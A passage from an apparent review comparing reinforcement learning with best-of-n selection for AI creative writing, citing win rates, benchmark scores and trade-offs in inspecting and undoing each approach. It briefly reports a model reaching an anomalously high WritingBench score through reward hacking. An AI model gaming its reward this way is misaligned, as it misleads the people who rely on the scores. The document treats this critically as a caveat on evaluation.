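Three projects from 2025 and 2026 used reinforcement learning to train models for writing. Lei and colleagues trained their generator on comparisons in which Qwen-Plus, with no special training as a judge, compared each new text with a reference text. Whenever the generator's text won, they replaced the reference with a slightly better one. Li and colleagues' *Rewarding Creativity* used the generative scorer described earlier, which agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined a scorer trained on 200,000 human choices with a second model that checks whether a text meets the stated requirements.

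| Project | Generator | Automatic evaluation | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of three benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 | 100 instructions, trained model preferred to the best fine-tuned rival |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen 72B | None for the stories | 300 prompts, 72.4% wins and 17.5% losses against the same model before reinforcement learning |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | WritingBench score rose from 6.1 to 7.9 | 200 items, 45.5% wins against training on the writing scorer alone |

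The automatic results are weaker evidence than they look. LLM judges produced all of them, though Lei and colleagues used different judges for training and testing. Both Lei and colleagues and Liao and colleagues also rely on WritingBench, and *Writing-Zero* reports that one of its models got an anomalously high score on that benchmark through reward hacking.

Li and colleagues' human evaluation is the most convincing of the three. Their model also beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, winning 59.1% of comparisons and losing 25.4%. Scorer quality mattered, because readers preferred their model 62.7% of the time to one trained the same way with a weaker scorer.

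Liao and colleagues' abstract gives a win rate of 72.75% instead of 45.5%. Counting every comparison their model didn't win as half a win, including any losses, gives exactly 72.75%, so 45.5% is the safer figure.

Smaller gains are also common. In *Writing-Zero*, people judged a model trained with a generative scorer better than one trained with a conventional scorer 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times, a difference that could be due to chance. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to write greetings, and reinforcement learning added 5.8% to its human rating compared with fine-tuning alone.

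### Training on one signal

Liao and colleagues also trained the same generator on each of their two signals separately. WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing quality, and WriteEval does so as a win rate against the best of six strong models' answers. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Training signal | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
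|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing scorer | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Requirement checker | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

With only the checker, writing quality fell on both benchmarks. Instruction following improved on ComplexBench but not on IFEval. With only the writing scorer, writing quality improved but instruction following got worse, and the average text grew to more than 1,400 tokens, which will often break a word limit.

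RLMR lowers the score of any text that breaks a requirement until it falls below the average for its group. Suppose three drafts score 8, 7 and 4, and the first breaks a word limit. RLMR deducts 4 points from the first draft, so the scores become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5. Training then makes only the second draft more likely.

Selection needs no such calculation, because a filter can remove the first draft. If the manager later decides that the word limit doesn't matter, they can remove the filter, whereas a trained generator would keep following the limit until someone retrained it.

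### Direct comparisons with best-of-n

None of these three projects compared its trained model with best-of-n selection from the generator it started with. That test would have taken little extra effort, since each team already had the generator, the scorer and a panel of readers.

Li and colleagues' trained model won 77% of comparisons with its starting point, counting ties as half. A rough calculation under the normal model suggests that best-of-16 with a scorer that is right 68.3% of the time would have won about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the scorer ranks several stories by one generator as well as it ranked the screenwriters' test pairs, which the researchers had designed to differ. Still, the trained model's advantage over plain selection may be modest.

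Earlier human trials favour selection or show little difference. Selection and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality in Stiennon and colleagues' project. Selection beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT and fine-tuning in the persuasion study. All three used generators from 2024 or earlier, and reinforcement learning methods have improved since.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* also describes a way to combine the two by training the generator specifically for best-of-n. As *n* grows, the generator learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, which training it to write one good draft would not reward.

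The most striking result against best-of-n comes from a method that involves no training. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote 50 attempts at each of 100 creative writing tasks and scored them itself. In one version, the model was given its earlier attempts and their scores before each new one. Its 50th attempt beat the best of 50 independent drafts in 93.8% of an automatic judge's comparisons, after adjusting for length. Human readers might favor it less strongly, and running the attempts one after another takes longer. But the result fits the Habermas Machine trials, where revising a statement after criticism seemed to help more than selection did.

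### What a user can inspect and undo

With selection, the manager can store all 16 drafts of each notice with their scores, which makes a complaint about a missing time easy to trace. If some rejected drafts gave the time, the scorer chose badly, and if none did, the problem lies in the prompt or the generator. Comparing chosen and rejected drafts over 50 notices would show whether the scorer keeps choosing longer ones. The manager could also run a new scorer on the stored drafts to see which choices would change, without generating anything. Speculative rejection loses part of this benefit because it leaves most rejected drafts unfinished.

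Selection is easier to undo than training, because a new scorer takes effect on the next text. Undoing training means reloading an earlier version of the generator, which discards the improvements along with the faults, and any later training has to start again. It also requires the developer to have kept the old parameters. Raychev and colleagues, for example, saved their generators every 50 training steps.

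Selection also makes the scorer easier to test. The generator doesn't change, so a within-task correlation measured on its drafts remains valid. During training, the generator's drafts become less like the texts the scorer was tested on. This may be one reason Raychev and colleagues' most accurate scorers often didn't train the best generators.

Training doesn't have to damage other abilities. Lei and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 on a test of general knowledge both before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on questions about very long documents rose from 27.6% to 31.8%, although the training included only writing tasks. Selection can't add abilities, because it returns only text that the generator would already write.

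That limit gives less protection as *n* grows, because each increase moves the output further from the generator's ordinary text, as *Sample, Don't Search* notes. An odd habit that appears in one draft in 1,000 will appear in fewer than 2% of pools of 16 drafts, but 63% of pools of 1,000.

Best-of-100 can't make any text more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original generator, while training has no such limit. A user who stays at 16 drafts therefore keeps most of selection's safety advantage over training. Speculative rejection weakens that advantage by making pools of thousands of drafts practical.
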